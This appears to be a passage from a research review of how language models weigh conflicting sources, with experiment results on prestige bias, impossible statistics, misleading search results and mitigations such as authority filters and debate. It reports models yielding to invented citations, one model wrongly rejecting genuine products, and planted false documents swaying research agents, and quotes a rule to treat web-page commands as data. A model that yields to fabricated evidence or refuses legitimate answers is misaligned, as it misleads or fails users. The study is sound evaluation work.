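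Under that rubric, a popular, long-established centrist site with a "mixed" factual record gets 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, which counts as high credibility. A small new site with a "high" factual record and a slight political lean gets 3 + 2 = 5, which counts as medium. Judging models by this score would make one that simply favoured famous outlets look more accurate than it is. The rubric dates from 2025, so it did not shape the ratings that Lin and colleagues combined in 2023, but those did include an earlier version of the service's ratings.

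### Prestigious journals and human experts

Models show similar preferences when they assess people and research. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied a candidate's institution and the journal that published their work, and found that the journal's prestige had the larger effect. *Prestige over merit* (2025) simulated peer review and found that models penalised authors from less prestigious institutions.

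*Prestige over merit* accepts that an affiliation can carry information about resources and track record. A reviewer who has read a submission should need that information much less than someone who hasn't. The models were also more likely to recommend rejecting submissions by women from low-prestige institutions, which is hard to defend as a judgement about the work.

Models also favor human experts. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models suggested answers that were no better than chance on average, and varied only their supposed source. The answers had much more influence when they were attributed to "human experts" than to friends or other language models, whether they were right or wrong. Experts usually do deserve more trust than friends, but here the label had no connection with accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much weight models should give it.

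In an earlier study, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when a model had written them. The preference for humans depends on the task, though. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked, but leaned towards the algorithms when choosing whose predictions to use, even where the humans had done better. Schuster and colleagues also had models choose between an answer from "User" and one from "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's answer and larger ones the user's, except for Gemma models, which always chose the user's.

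### How to tell whether a preference is earned

Models have good reason to favour institutions when little else is known. A civil registry usually works from documents, while anyone can post a birth date on social media. Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but they warn that lobbyists can capture an institution and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account. People can also find an individual more credible than an institution. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

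Invented sources, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, have no record of accuracy, so they can't show whether a model's preference follows reliability. A preference for registries might reflect how often real ones are right, or only how respectfully people write about them.

Models' preference for popular sources is a reason to suspect the latter. Popularity can go with accuracy, since careful outlets attract readers, but search engines already favor popular sites, so a model that also favors them counts popularity twice. The model would be trusting a source because the public does, much as it might trust one because of its search ranking.

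To settle the question, researchers would need real disagreements with known answers. For each pair of source types and each subject, they could collect cases in which the two gave conflicting answers and later evidence showed which was right. They could then compare two numbers:

deserved ratio = cases where X was right / cases where Y was right

model's ratio = odds of X's answer with sources / odds of X's answer without sources

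Suppose registries and social media users disagree about 200 birth dates, and the registries are right about 180, so the deserved ratio is 180/20 = 9. Suppose also that police forces and eyewitnesses disagree about 200 cases of alleged police misconduct, and each side is right in 100, so the deserved ratio is 1. If a model moves from even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the official source in both situations, it trusts the registries too little and the police too much. No single ranking of source types could be right for both.

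Researchers could also separate popularity from reliability by comparing outlets that make the same number of mistakes but have audiences of very different sizes. A model that weighted sources by reliability would give these outlets equal weight.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' data come closest to this, but the researchers assigned figures to news sites at random, so the reliable sites in their test were no more likely to be right than the others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) varied how reliable the prompt said a source was, and it argues that judging whether a model defers too much requires verified evidence of the source's competence.

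About 200 disagreements on each subject would usually be enough to tell a source that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. A fair sample may be harder to get than a large one, because the disputes that get settled are mostly those that are easy to check, and official sources may do better on these than on disputes that nobody resolves.

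## Do models use the signs of good evidence that they recognise?

A model may trust the wrong source because it lacks good information about how often each source is right, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. Researchers test for the second problem by putting a source's record, its methods or the origin of its evidence in the prompt. They then check separately whether the model can identify the better evidence and whether better evidence changes its answer.

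### An early test with real web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame raises the risk of cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. They gave a model one paragraph that answered yes and one that answered no, in both orders, and recorded its answer. The paragraphs came without web addresses or dates, so the study shows what kind of text persuaded models but not which sources did, as Schuster and colleagues point out.

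A paragraph's win rate was the share of these contests in which the model sided with it. For example, a paragraph that faced five opponents, once in each order, and won 7 of the 10 contests would have a win rate of 70%. The researchers had another model edit the paragraphs, then measured how the win rates changed. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate considerably. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the tone more neutral, made little difference or lowered the win rate.

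Among the unedited paragraphs, those closer in meaning to the question also won more often with every model except GPT-4. A dense retriever ranks documents by the same kind of similarity. A model that favours these paragraphs therefore counts relevance twice, once through the ranking and again when it weighs the text.

Wan and colleagues contrast this with people, who look for references and a neutral tone. It isn't clear that ignoring these features was a mistake, though, because adding references or rewriting the text around a claim doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

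The models in the study included LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The researchers asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, and the ratings were only weakly related to the models' choices. Newer models can usually identify the better source if the prompt sets out the facts. Newer experiments also vary evidence of whether a claim is true, such as a source's past accuracy, so a model is less justified in ignoring it.

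### Swapping two sources' records

In *What Counts as Evidence?* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. Suppose one observer reports the upper cabinet and another the lower. According to the prompt, trusted checks confirmed 7 of the first observer's 8 earlier reports and 4 of the second's 8. Another version swaps the two observers' records and keeps everything else the same.

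The model gets two kinds of request, in separate conversations. One asks which observer has the better record, and the other asks which location the evidence supports. The researchers measure how much the swap changes the choice of location:

swap effect = P(lower cabinet, when its observer has the 7/8 record) − P(lower cabinet, when its observer has the 4/8 record)

If a model chose the lower cabinet in 90% of scenarios when the strong record supported it and in 20% when the weak record did, the swap effect would be 70 percentage points.

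A model that uses the records well should show a large effect. On a question with two possible answers, a source that is right 4 times in 8 is no better than a coin toss. If exactly one observer is right and the records are a fair guide, the odds favour the better observer by (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. The prompt also includes a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day, which might make one cabinet more likely. Unless that record favours one cabinet by more than 7 to 1, a model that always gives the more probable answer should change its choice after every swap, which is an effect of 100 points.

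The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. All columns except the first are in percentage points.

| Model | Named the better source | Swap of records | Independent rather than shared evidence | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 22.7 | +39.4 |
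| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | +5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B named the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records never changed its choice. Swapping them changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 both always identified the more reliable source, but the swap affected Grok far more.

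The 99.5% overstates how well Qwen3.8-27B understood the records. It could tell which of two unequal records was better, but it rarely recognised when two records were equal. It did so in only 0.3% of scenarios when both observers had been right 7 times in 8, and in 3% when both had been right 4 times in 8. GPT-6 Sol recognised equal records 99% of the time. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B gave both observers' exact scores correctly only 36% of the time.

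Failure to identify the better source still can't explain most of these results. Qwen3.5-27B had a swap effect of 0.7 points overall, and the same in scenarios where it correctly identified the better source both times. Misreading the records was part of the problem for InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller model that identified the better source only about half the time. Its swap effect rose from 4.7 to 13.8 points when the researchers counted only the scenarios where it identified the better source both times.

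### Independent evidence and copies

The researchers also varied whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one. A model should be more willing to accept two reports based on separate observations, because copies add no weight. This change shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7.

Sol's result may be sensible, although it looks like a failure. Suppose the trusted record puts the binder in the upper cabinet at 10:00, and two later reports put it in the lower one. If both observers have been right 4 times in 8, their reports provide no evidence of a move, whether or not they are independent. If both have been right 7 times in 8, two reports based on a single observation multiply the odds of a move by 7, and two independent observations multiply them by 49. In that case, independence changes which location is more probable only if the model started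 with odds against a move of between 7 to 1 and 49 to 1.

Sol relied almost entirely on the observers' records. Improving both observers' records from 4 in 8 to 7 in 8 moved its choices by 94.3 points, compared with 10.9 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also gave independence nearly as much weight when the observers were no better than chance, even though agreement between such observers is not evidence. A high score on this measure therefore does not always indicate good judgement.

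Another test built up the evidence in steps. First, one messenger passed on one observation. The messenger then repeated it, a second messenger passed on the same observation, and finally the second messenger passed on a separate observation. The table shows how many points each step added to the choice the reports supported.

| Model | Same messenger repeats the report | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
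|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

All five models responded most to the separate observation. When a prompt states where each report came from, these models can tell a copy from new evidence and act on the difference. Qwen3.5-27B did so even though it ignored the observers' records, so a model can use one sign of good evidence well while ignoring another. Claude Opus 4.7 gave noticeable weight to mere repetition, while repetition made Sol less likely to accept the claim.

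### When the order of the text matters

Zhang and colleagues placed the paragraph containing the later reports either before or after the one containing the trusted record. They left every time stamp unchanged, so the order of the text should have made no difference. In the table of eight models, a positive number means that the model favoured what it read first, and a negative number means that it favoured what it read last.

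Qwen3.5-27B and InternVL3.5-14B had position effects of about 40 points in opposite directions. An assistant built on Qwen3.5-27B would favour the last page in its input, while one built on InternVL3.5-14B would favour the first. If a search system listed its best results first, only the InternVL assistant would appear to rely on the ranking, but both would be responding to the pages' position, which has no bearing on truth.

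Text order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices, which depended instead on when events happened. Its choices shifted by 99.8 points when the reports described the binder's position at 12:00, after the trusted record, rather than at 8:00, before it.

These differences appeared only when the evidence did not settle the answer. When the prompt included a trusted record of where the binder was at the time in question, each of the eight models in the table was right at least 96% of the time.

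### Impossible statistics

The scenarios with observers and cabinets give the model a score for each source. On the web, a model usually has to judge a source by its description of its methods. In an experiment published in June 2026, Pradhan and Goley gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of a company's customers who stay. Each model had to give its own estimate.

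In one version, an internal analyst puts customer retention at 75%, while a senior colleague, a bank and another company put it at 45%, 48% and 45%. The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The analyst's figure is 75%, and the other three sources average 46%. If the model estimates 66%, the index is (66 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 20/29, or about 0.69. An index of 0 means that the model's estimate equals the average of the other three, and 1 means that it equals the analyst's figure. A plain average of all four sources would give 0.25.

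The analyst sometimes gave only the figure and sometimes described an analysis of 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts. The most detailed versions added a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precise the estimate is. This interval was either valid (72% to 78%) or impossibly narrow (74.97% to 75.03%). With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is about √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, more than 50 times as wide as the impossible one.

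A plausible account of methods with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim. This is reasonable, since a careful analysis deserves more weight than a guess. But impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, beyond the effect of describing the methods. If the description alone gave an index of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. They should have added nothing, and arguably should have lowered the index, because they suggest a serious mistake or made-up results.

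The models seemed to find the analyst more credible when given impossible statistics, and not just to shift their estimates towards precise numbers. To test this, the researchers asked models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. The models picked the analyst 76% to 100% of the time with impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% for a bare claim.

When the analyst described methods that didn't suit the task, the description had little influence on the models, so they weren't persuaded by just any technical language. Their failure with impossible statistics was more specific. They responded to whether the methods sounded right, but hardly at all to whether those methods could have produced the results.

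The models also gave little weight to a source's interests, one of the kinds of evidence that Goldman recommends. Disclosing that a source had a stake in the matter moved the index by only 0.018 on average. Some disclosures were easy to miss, however. One was the remark that a company "came in on the B", meaning that it had invested in an earlier funding round.

### What the models could detect

Pradhan and Goley also showed the models each claim on its own and asked them to act as statistical reviewers. The six models identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time. Their success with the other two topics varied much more.

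The example from marketing is harder. An analyst compares sales in 14 regions, half of which were shown the advertisement. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions out of 14, so a test that compares the real result with every possible assignment can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. The models identified this flaw between 0% and 23% of the time, so their trust in the figure may largely reflect a lack of statistical knowledge.

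The customer retention example is better evidence that models have an ability they don't use. In the group chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible range in 29% of its reasoning traces (the working it writes out before answering), but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.5 described the range as extraordinarily narrow, then judged the analyst's figure the most rigorous and answered 75%.

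The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several sources, because the instructions changed too. Asking a model to review a claim for statistical issues prompts it to look for them, and all six models also criticised valid claims. The experiment does show that models seldom run the check when their task is to produce an estimate.

The researchers tried three additions to the instructions. The first, a general request to evaluate all sources critically, had little effect. The second told models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as a range too narrow for the sample. The table adds the reported changes to each model's original index.

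| Model | No addition: valid / impossible | Told to verify: valid / impossible | Checklist: valid / impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
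| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |

The instruction to verify lowered trust in good and bad evidence alike. Sonnet's index fell by 0.17 for valid statistics and 0.15 for impossible ones, so it became more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. Pradhan and Goley conclude the same about the checklist, but their figures are somewhat more encouraging. With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. GPT-5.4's trust fell by only 0.04 for valid statistics and by 0.22 for impossible ones. However, the checklist named the flaws in advance, which someone using an assistant could rarely do.

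To test whether a fact can be read from a model's internal activity, the researchers used simple classifiers called probes. They trained each probe on one topic and tested it on another. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe tried to read | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statistics were possible, with the claim shown alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |
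| Whether the statistics were possible, in the group chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Whether the methods suited the task, in the group chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Just before the models started to answer in the group chat, the probes could detect whether the methods were suitable but not whether the statistics were possible. This suggests that the models hadn't detected the impossible statistics, rather than that they had detected them but didn't use that information. The result isn't conclusive, because the information could be present in a form that the probes can't detect. The scores for statistics also count a probe as successful if it is consistently wrong on the new topic, because reversing its answers would make them right.

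Turning reasoning on didn't fix the problem in any of the four models that allowed the comparison. Further training didn't fix it in OLMo 3 either. As training progressed, the difference between the model's index for suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Agreement that only looks independent

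Web pages rarely show when they rely on the same evidence. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how often 13 models, acting as search agents, endorsed a false recommendation when some of their search results were misleading. The questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

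In a closer test of Gemini 3 Flash, false endorsement rose with the number of distinct sources that agreed, and was about twice as common with three as with one. Neither repeating a single source nor changing the rank of the misleading results made a real difference. The researchers ran this test only on Gemini 3 Flash, which was the most easily misled of the 13 models, so the pattern may not hold for the others.

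Schuster and colleagues found that a repeated claim can override a stronger source, which seems to conflict with the finding that repetition did not sway Gemini. But they tested smaller open-weight models on pairs of short tables, where a second copy made up a large part of the input. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of repetition varied between models and could be negative, so there may be no general rule, and the two findings may not conflict.

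The results on agreement are easier to reconcile. The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios stated which reports shared an observation, and models gave much more weight to reports that did not. In Chen and colleagues' test, the sources looked separate, but their agreement was no sign of truth. Counting separate sources was sensible in Zhang's scenarios but misled the model in Chen's test, where it had no information about where the claims came from.

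A model can also endorse few false options because it rejects too much. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models for recommendations about add-ons for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every false option, but in 8 of 10 cases with ordinary search results, it also denied that a genuine product, or a genuine way to use it, was legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini gave sound answers in all 10 ordinary cases but endorsed the false option in all 10 misleading ones.

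### Lack of ability or lack of use?

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate good judgement from general scepticism. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied it to seven models whose users challenged their answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Their measure of discrimination is:

d′ = z(share of right challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

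z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that accepts 84% of correct challenges and 16% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If an instruction makes the model more sceptical, so that it accepts 50% of correct challenges and 2.3% of incorrect ones, d′ is still 0 − (−2) = 2. The model accepts fewer incorrect challenges, but it is no better at telling them from correct ones.

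The GPT-6 models did best, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. When users cited a textbook that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily than they did to plain disagreement, and four became worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so the citations should have helped a model that recognised real titles. Like the impossible statistics, the citations seem to have persuaded models mainly by looking like evidence. But pressure from a user differs from a conflict between web pages, and models may have learned to be agreeable to users in particular.

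The experiments show both kinds of failure. Failures on the marketing statistic were mostly failures of ability, as were those on the records that InternVL3.5-8B misread. The clearest evidence that models fail to use signs they recognise comes from Zhang and colleagues' attempts to change how three Qwen models weighed the evidence. Restating the facts about the sources just before the question raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points, while filler text of about the same length as the longer additions left it at 0.2. When the researchers organised the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect reached 64.4 points. The model had all the relevant facts from the start and could act on them.

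This didn't work for every model. Qwen3.5-9B's swap effect stayed below 1 point with every addition, although it could usually name the better source. In a separate test, restating the observers' exact scores left Qwen3.8-27B's effect at zero. These models might have judged the trusted record from earlier in the day to be stronger than either observer, which would be a reason to keep the same answer. Or they might not have used a source's record when deciding what to believe. The swap alone can't distinguish these explanations.

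Asking a model directly about a source also signals that the source's quality matters. Zhang and colleagues asked their question about records in a separate conversation, and Pradhan and Goley explicitly told their reviewers to look for flaws. High scores in such tests show what a model can do when someone points it to the right check. A user who asks for the maximum penalty under the invented law gives no such hint, so whether the assistant rejects the $8.7 million figure depends on whether it looks, unprompted, for the compliance review that the article cites.

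## Which changes make assistants weigh sources better

Whether an assistant checks a source unprompted depends partly on what its developer has asked for. Developers can also change the model's input, its training, or what happens to its answer before a user sees it. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these changes.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It classes search results as "conversational inputs", along with documents and other tool outputs, and asks Claude to use good judgement with all of them. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites.

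A web search fits both descriptions, because the search engine is a well-established tool but some of the pages it returns come from unreliable sites. The passage doesn't mention the order of results, so it leaves open whether a high rank counts as the output of a trusted tool. It also doesn't explain how to recognise an unreliable site or what to do when two respectable ones disagree.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, says that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". This means models should treat any commands hidden in the page as information and not obey them. The rule doesn't cover whether to accept the page's claims, so a model could follow it perfectly and still accept a page's figure of $8.7 million for the penalty.

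One example in the Spec comes closer to judging a source. A user asks about a US tax credit, and the assistant finds a page that tells visitors to put their social security number and income into a web address. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep searching and direct the user to the tax authority's own resources, but the danger is a leak of private data rather than a wrong answer.

OpenAI also recommends that developers give the assistant enough information about each tool to judge how trustworthy it is. For example, a developer could explain that a search tool ranks pages by similarity to the query and doesn't check their accuracy.

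OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec's Chain of Command resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It can't resolve a conflict between two web pages, because neither has any authority to give instructions.

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance applies when a user asks why the penalty is $8.7 million, because the question itself contains the mistake. When the mistake is in the search results, the assistant has to notice it before it can apply the guidance.

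### Shuffling the results and supplying more text

The simplest way to keep a model from trusting a page because of its rank is to shuffle the results before the model sees them. A manipulated page then gains nothing from reaching rank 1, but the model still makes mistakes. In Xiao and Yu's search test, MiniMax M2.5's error rate was about 69% or 3%, depending on which document came first, so random ordering should give an error rate of about 36%.

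A developer can test whether the order of two conflicting documents affects the answer by running the model twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the answer changes, the order probably decided it, and the assistant should look for more evidence or report the conflict. This test doubles the computation in the final step, and an answer will sometimes change by chance alone.

Shuffling search results before the model chooses which pages to open throws away useful information. Suppose the only page that answers a question is at rank 2 of ten, and the model opens the first three. With the original order it always opens the right page, but after a shuffle it opens it only 30% of the time. It makes more sense to use the ranking to choose which pages to read, then shuffle their full texts before the model weighs them.

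Supplying full texts also means the model doesn't have to choose what to open. The order of the evidence hardly mattered when Xiao and Yu supplied all of it, though opening more counter-evidence during a search didn't always help. More text doesn't protect the model if none of it contradicts the false page. When Zhu and colleagues added one misleading document to what their research systems could retrieve, the share of reports that adopted its conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. Three such documents raised it only to 61.0%, so removing duplicates would have prevented few of these errors.

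Details about a source can help a model weigh it, but the model may judge the source's authority better without the page's text. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five open-weight models to rate the authority of web domains and compared the ratings with the domains' PageRank scores. When Qwen3-32B scored a list of domain names, its ratings correlated with PageRank at 0.74. Adding text from each site lowered the correlation to 0.63. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.66 to 0.27.

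The text did help Qwen3-14B choose between two sites with nearly the same PageRank, raising its accuracy from 52% with names alone to 84%. A developer might therefore have the model compare the sources by name first, and read the pages when it can't decide from the names.

### Keeping only authoritative sources

Yao and colleagues also tested whether filtering by authority improves answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, including whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion. For each question, they collected ten pages through Bing, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank.

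For each filter, a model scored all ten pages, and the best-scoring ones went into the input for the final answer. The authority filter used only web addresses. The relevance filter scored how well each page matched the question, and the utility filter scored how useful it seemed for answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each filter kept one page.

| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
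|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

The authority filter helped every model, raising Qwen3-14B's correct answers from 70 to 92 out of 120. Keeping only the most relevant page made four of the five models do worse than they did with no filter, which is direct evidence that the page that best matches a question can be a poor source for the answer.

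Yao and colleagues chose subjects where low-authority sites often give plausible but wrong answers, so a filter would probably help less with everyday searches. The models they tested were also fairly small, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off. A stronger model might have made better use of all ten pages.

A filter that keeps only one page also hides any disagreement among sources. Keeping more pages lowers accuracy only slightly. Qwen3-14B got 92 questions right with the most authoritative page, 90 with the top three and 88 with the top five. With five pages, an assistant is much more likely to notice that its sources conflict.

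Anyone can invent an authoritative name, a weakness of filtering by name that these questions didn't test. Zhu and colleagues attributed their misleading documents to made-up institutions at three levels of prestige, with matching web addresses, and kept the quality of the writing the same. Their open-source systems adopted the false conclusion in 46.2% of reports when the source had low authority and 61.0% when it had high authority. For Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 8% and 54%. A filter that judged names by how they sound would keep the most dangerous of these documents, so it would also need to check that the institution exists and that the page belongs to it.

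### Working out reliability from agreement

A search system can also estimate how reliable sites are by comparing their answers to many questions, without purchased ratings or links. A site that usually agrees with other reliable sites is probably reliable itself. Because each site's estimate depends on the others, the calculation can start with a rough guess and improve it step by step.

Suppose sites A, B and C independently answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. A is right on 90, B on 80 and C on 70, but the system doesn't know this. If their mistakes are unrelated, it would expect to see the following pattern:

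| Who agrees | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three | 51 |
| B and C, against A | 11 |
| A and C, against B | 15 |
| A and B, against C | 23 |

The system starts by treating the majority answer as correct on every question. A gave the majority answer on 89 of the 100 questions, B on 85 and C on 77, so their first scores are 89%, 85% and 77%.

It then uses these scores to reconsider each answer. If a, b and c are the odds that each site is right, the chance that A is right when the other two disagree with it is:

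P(A is right) = a / (a + b × c)

The first scores give odds of about 8.1 for A (0.89/0.11), 5.7 for B and 3.3 for C. The chance is 8.1/(8.1 + 5.7 × 3.3), or about 30%, compared with zero under the majority vote. The system does the same for the other three patterns, then calculates new scores by weighting each answer by its chance of being right. It repeats both steps until the scores stop changing.

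| Stage | A | B | C | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89% | 85% | 77% | 0% |
| After one update | 88% | 82% | 72% | 30% |
| Final | 90% | 80% | 70% | 49% |

The final scores match the true ones, although the system never received a correct answer. A now gets almost as much weight as B and C together.

Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google applied this idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. The software sometimes misread a page, so their model estimated reading errors separately from the site's own errors. Otherwise an accurate site with an awkward layout would have looked unreliable. Most of the 15 celebrity gossip sites that the researchers looked at had a high PageRank, which is based on links, but all 15 scored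 in the bottom half for trust.

Jeongyeon Hwang and colleagues applied the method to RAG in 2025. Their system estimates each source's reliability in advance by cross-checking many answers. For a new question, it retrieves documents from a few sources that are both reliable and relevant, then takes a vote weighted by reliability.

The method fails when one site copies another. Suppose C starts copying every answer from B. B and C now agree on all 100 questions, while A, which is still right on 90, agrees with them on 74. The majority vote therefore gives B and C scores of 100% and A a score of 74%. Repeating the calculation doesn't change the scores, because a site with a perfect score outweighs all the sites that disagree with it.

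The system therefore chooses B's answer in all 26 disagreements, even though A is right in 18 of them. It gets 80 answers right, but would have got 90 by following A alone. The estimates are worse than useless here because they rate the best of the three sites as the only unreliable one.

In 2009, Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed detecting copying between sources by looking for shared mistakes, as scholars do with old manuscripts. This is harder with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so sources can share a mistake without copying. Common misconceptions also look like copying, and they can make a careful site look unreliable because it disagrees with the others.

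The method also needs many questions that the same sites have answered, so it suits a search company with a large database better than an assistant with one question and ten pages. A new site has no score, and a site with an excellent record on dates of birth may be unreliable on statutes.

### Training models to use credibility labels

A reliability score is useful only if the model acts on it. In 2024, Ruotong Pan and colleagues trained models to do this, using documents with credibility labels based on factors such as the source's authority. The models learn to base their answers on the documents with better labels.

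Boyi Deng and colleagues found a way to do something similar without further training. A language model's attention weights control how much each part of its input influences the words it produces. Their method, CrAM, finds the parts of the model where misleading documents have the most influence, then lowers those parts' attention weights for documents with low credibility scores. They reported in 2025 that CrAM improved performance by more than 20% when some of the documents contained misinformation, and that it did better than the trained models they compared it with.

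Both methods make the model follow the labels, so their results are only as reliable as the person or system that supplies those labels. If the labels come from a search ranking, a model trained this way will show more borrowed trust than before. Schuster and colleagues' training to ignore repetition has a similar limit, because it preserved the model's existing source preferences.

A small test by Liu and colleagues suggests that asking a model to label the trustworthiness of its sources may add little. They had gpt-oss-20b judge its retrieved documents this way before it revised its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or one more correct answer for every 625 questions. The model already had information from an earlier step about which claims its documents disagreed on, so the test measures only what the trust judgement added.

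### Debate between copies of a model

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Han Wang and colleagues gave each retrieved document to a separate copy of the model, which answered the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, summarised the answers. The other copies then read the summary and could defend or change their answers in further rounds. The aggregator wrote the final answer, which could include several correct answers if the question was ambiguous.

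Each copy of the model reads one document, so none can skip a page or stop after the first. Order can affect only the aggregator, which receives all the answers together. Each copy also has to make a case for its document, so a minority view is less likely to be overlooked in a long input.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the method beat ordinary RAG by up to 11.4 percentage points on ambiguous questions and up to 15.8 points on a test with misleading documents. The researchers also built a harder test that combined ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant pages, with unequal numbers of documents behind each answer. Ordinary RAG with the same model scored only 32.6% on it, and debate also fell well short of a perfect score, especially as the evidence became more unbalanced.

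That weakness arises partly because each advocate sees only one document. If three pages copy one false claim and a single page corrects it, the false claim gets three advocates. Each can argue competently from its own document but can't tell that the other two have the same origin. The advocates are also copies of the same model, so they are likely to share mistaken beliefs from its training. A developer could reduce the duplication problem by grouping pages with a common origin and giving each group one advocate.

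Debate also takes many more calls to the model. Ten documents and three rounds require 33 calls, 30 for the copies' answers and three for the summaries, while ordinary RAG might use one.

### Instructions to verify, and a second check

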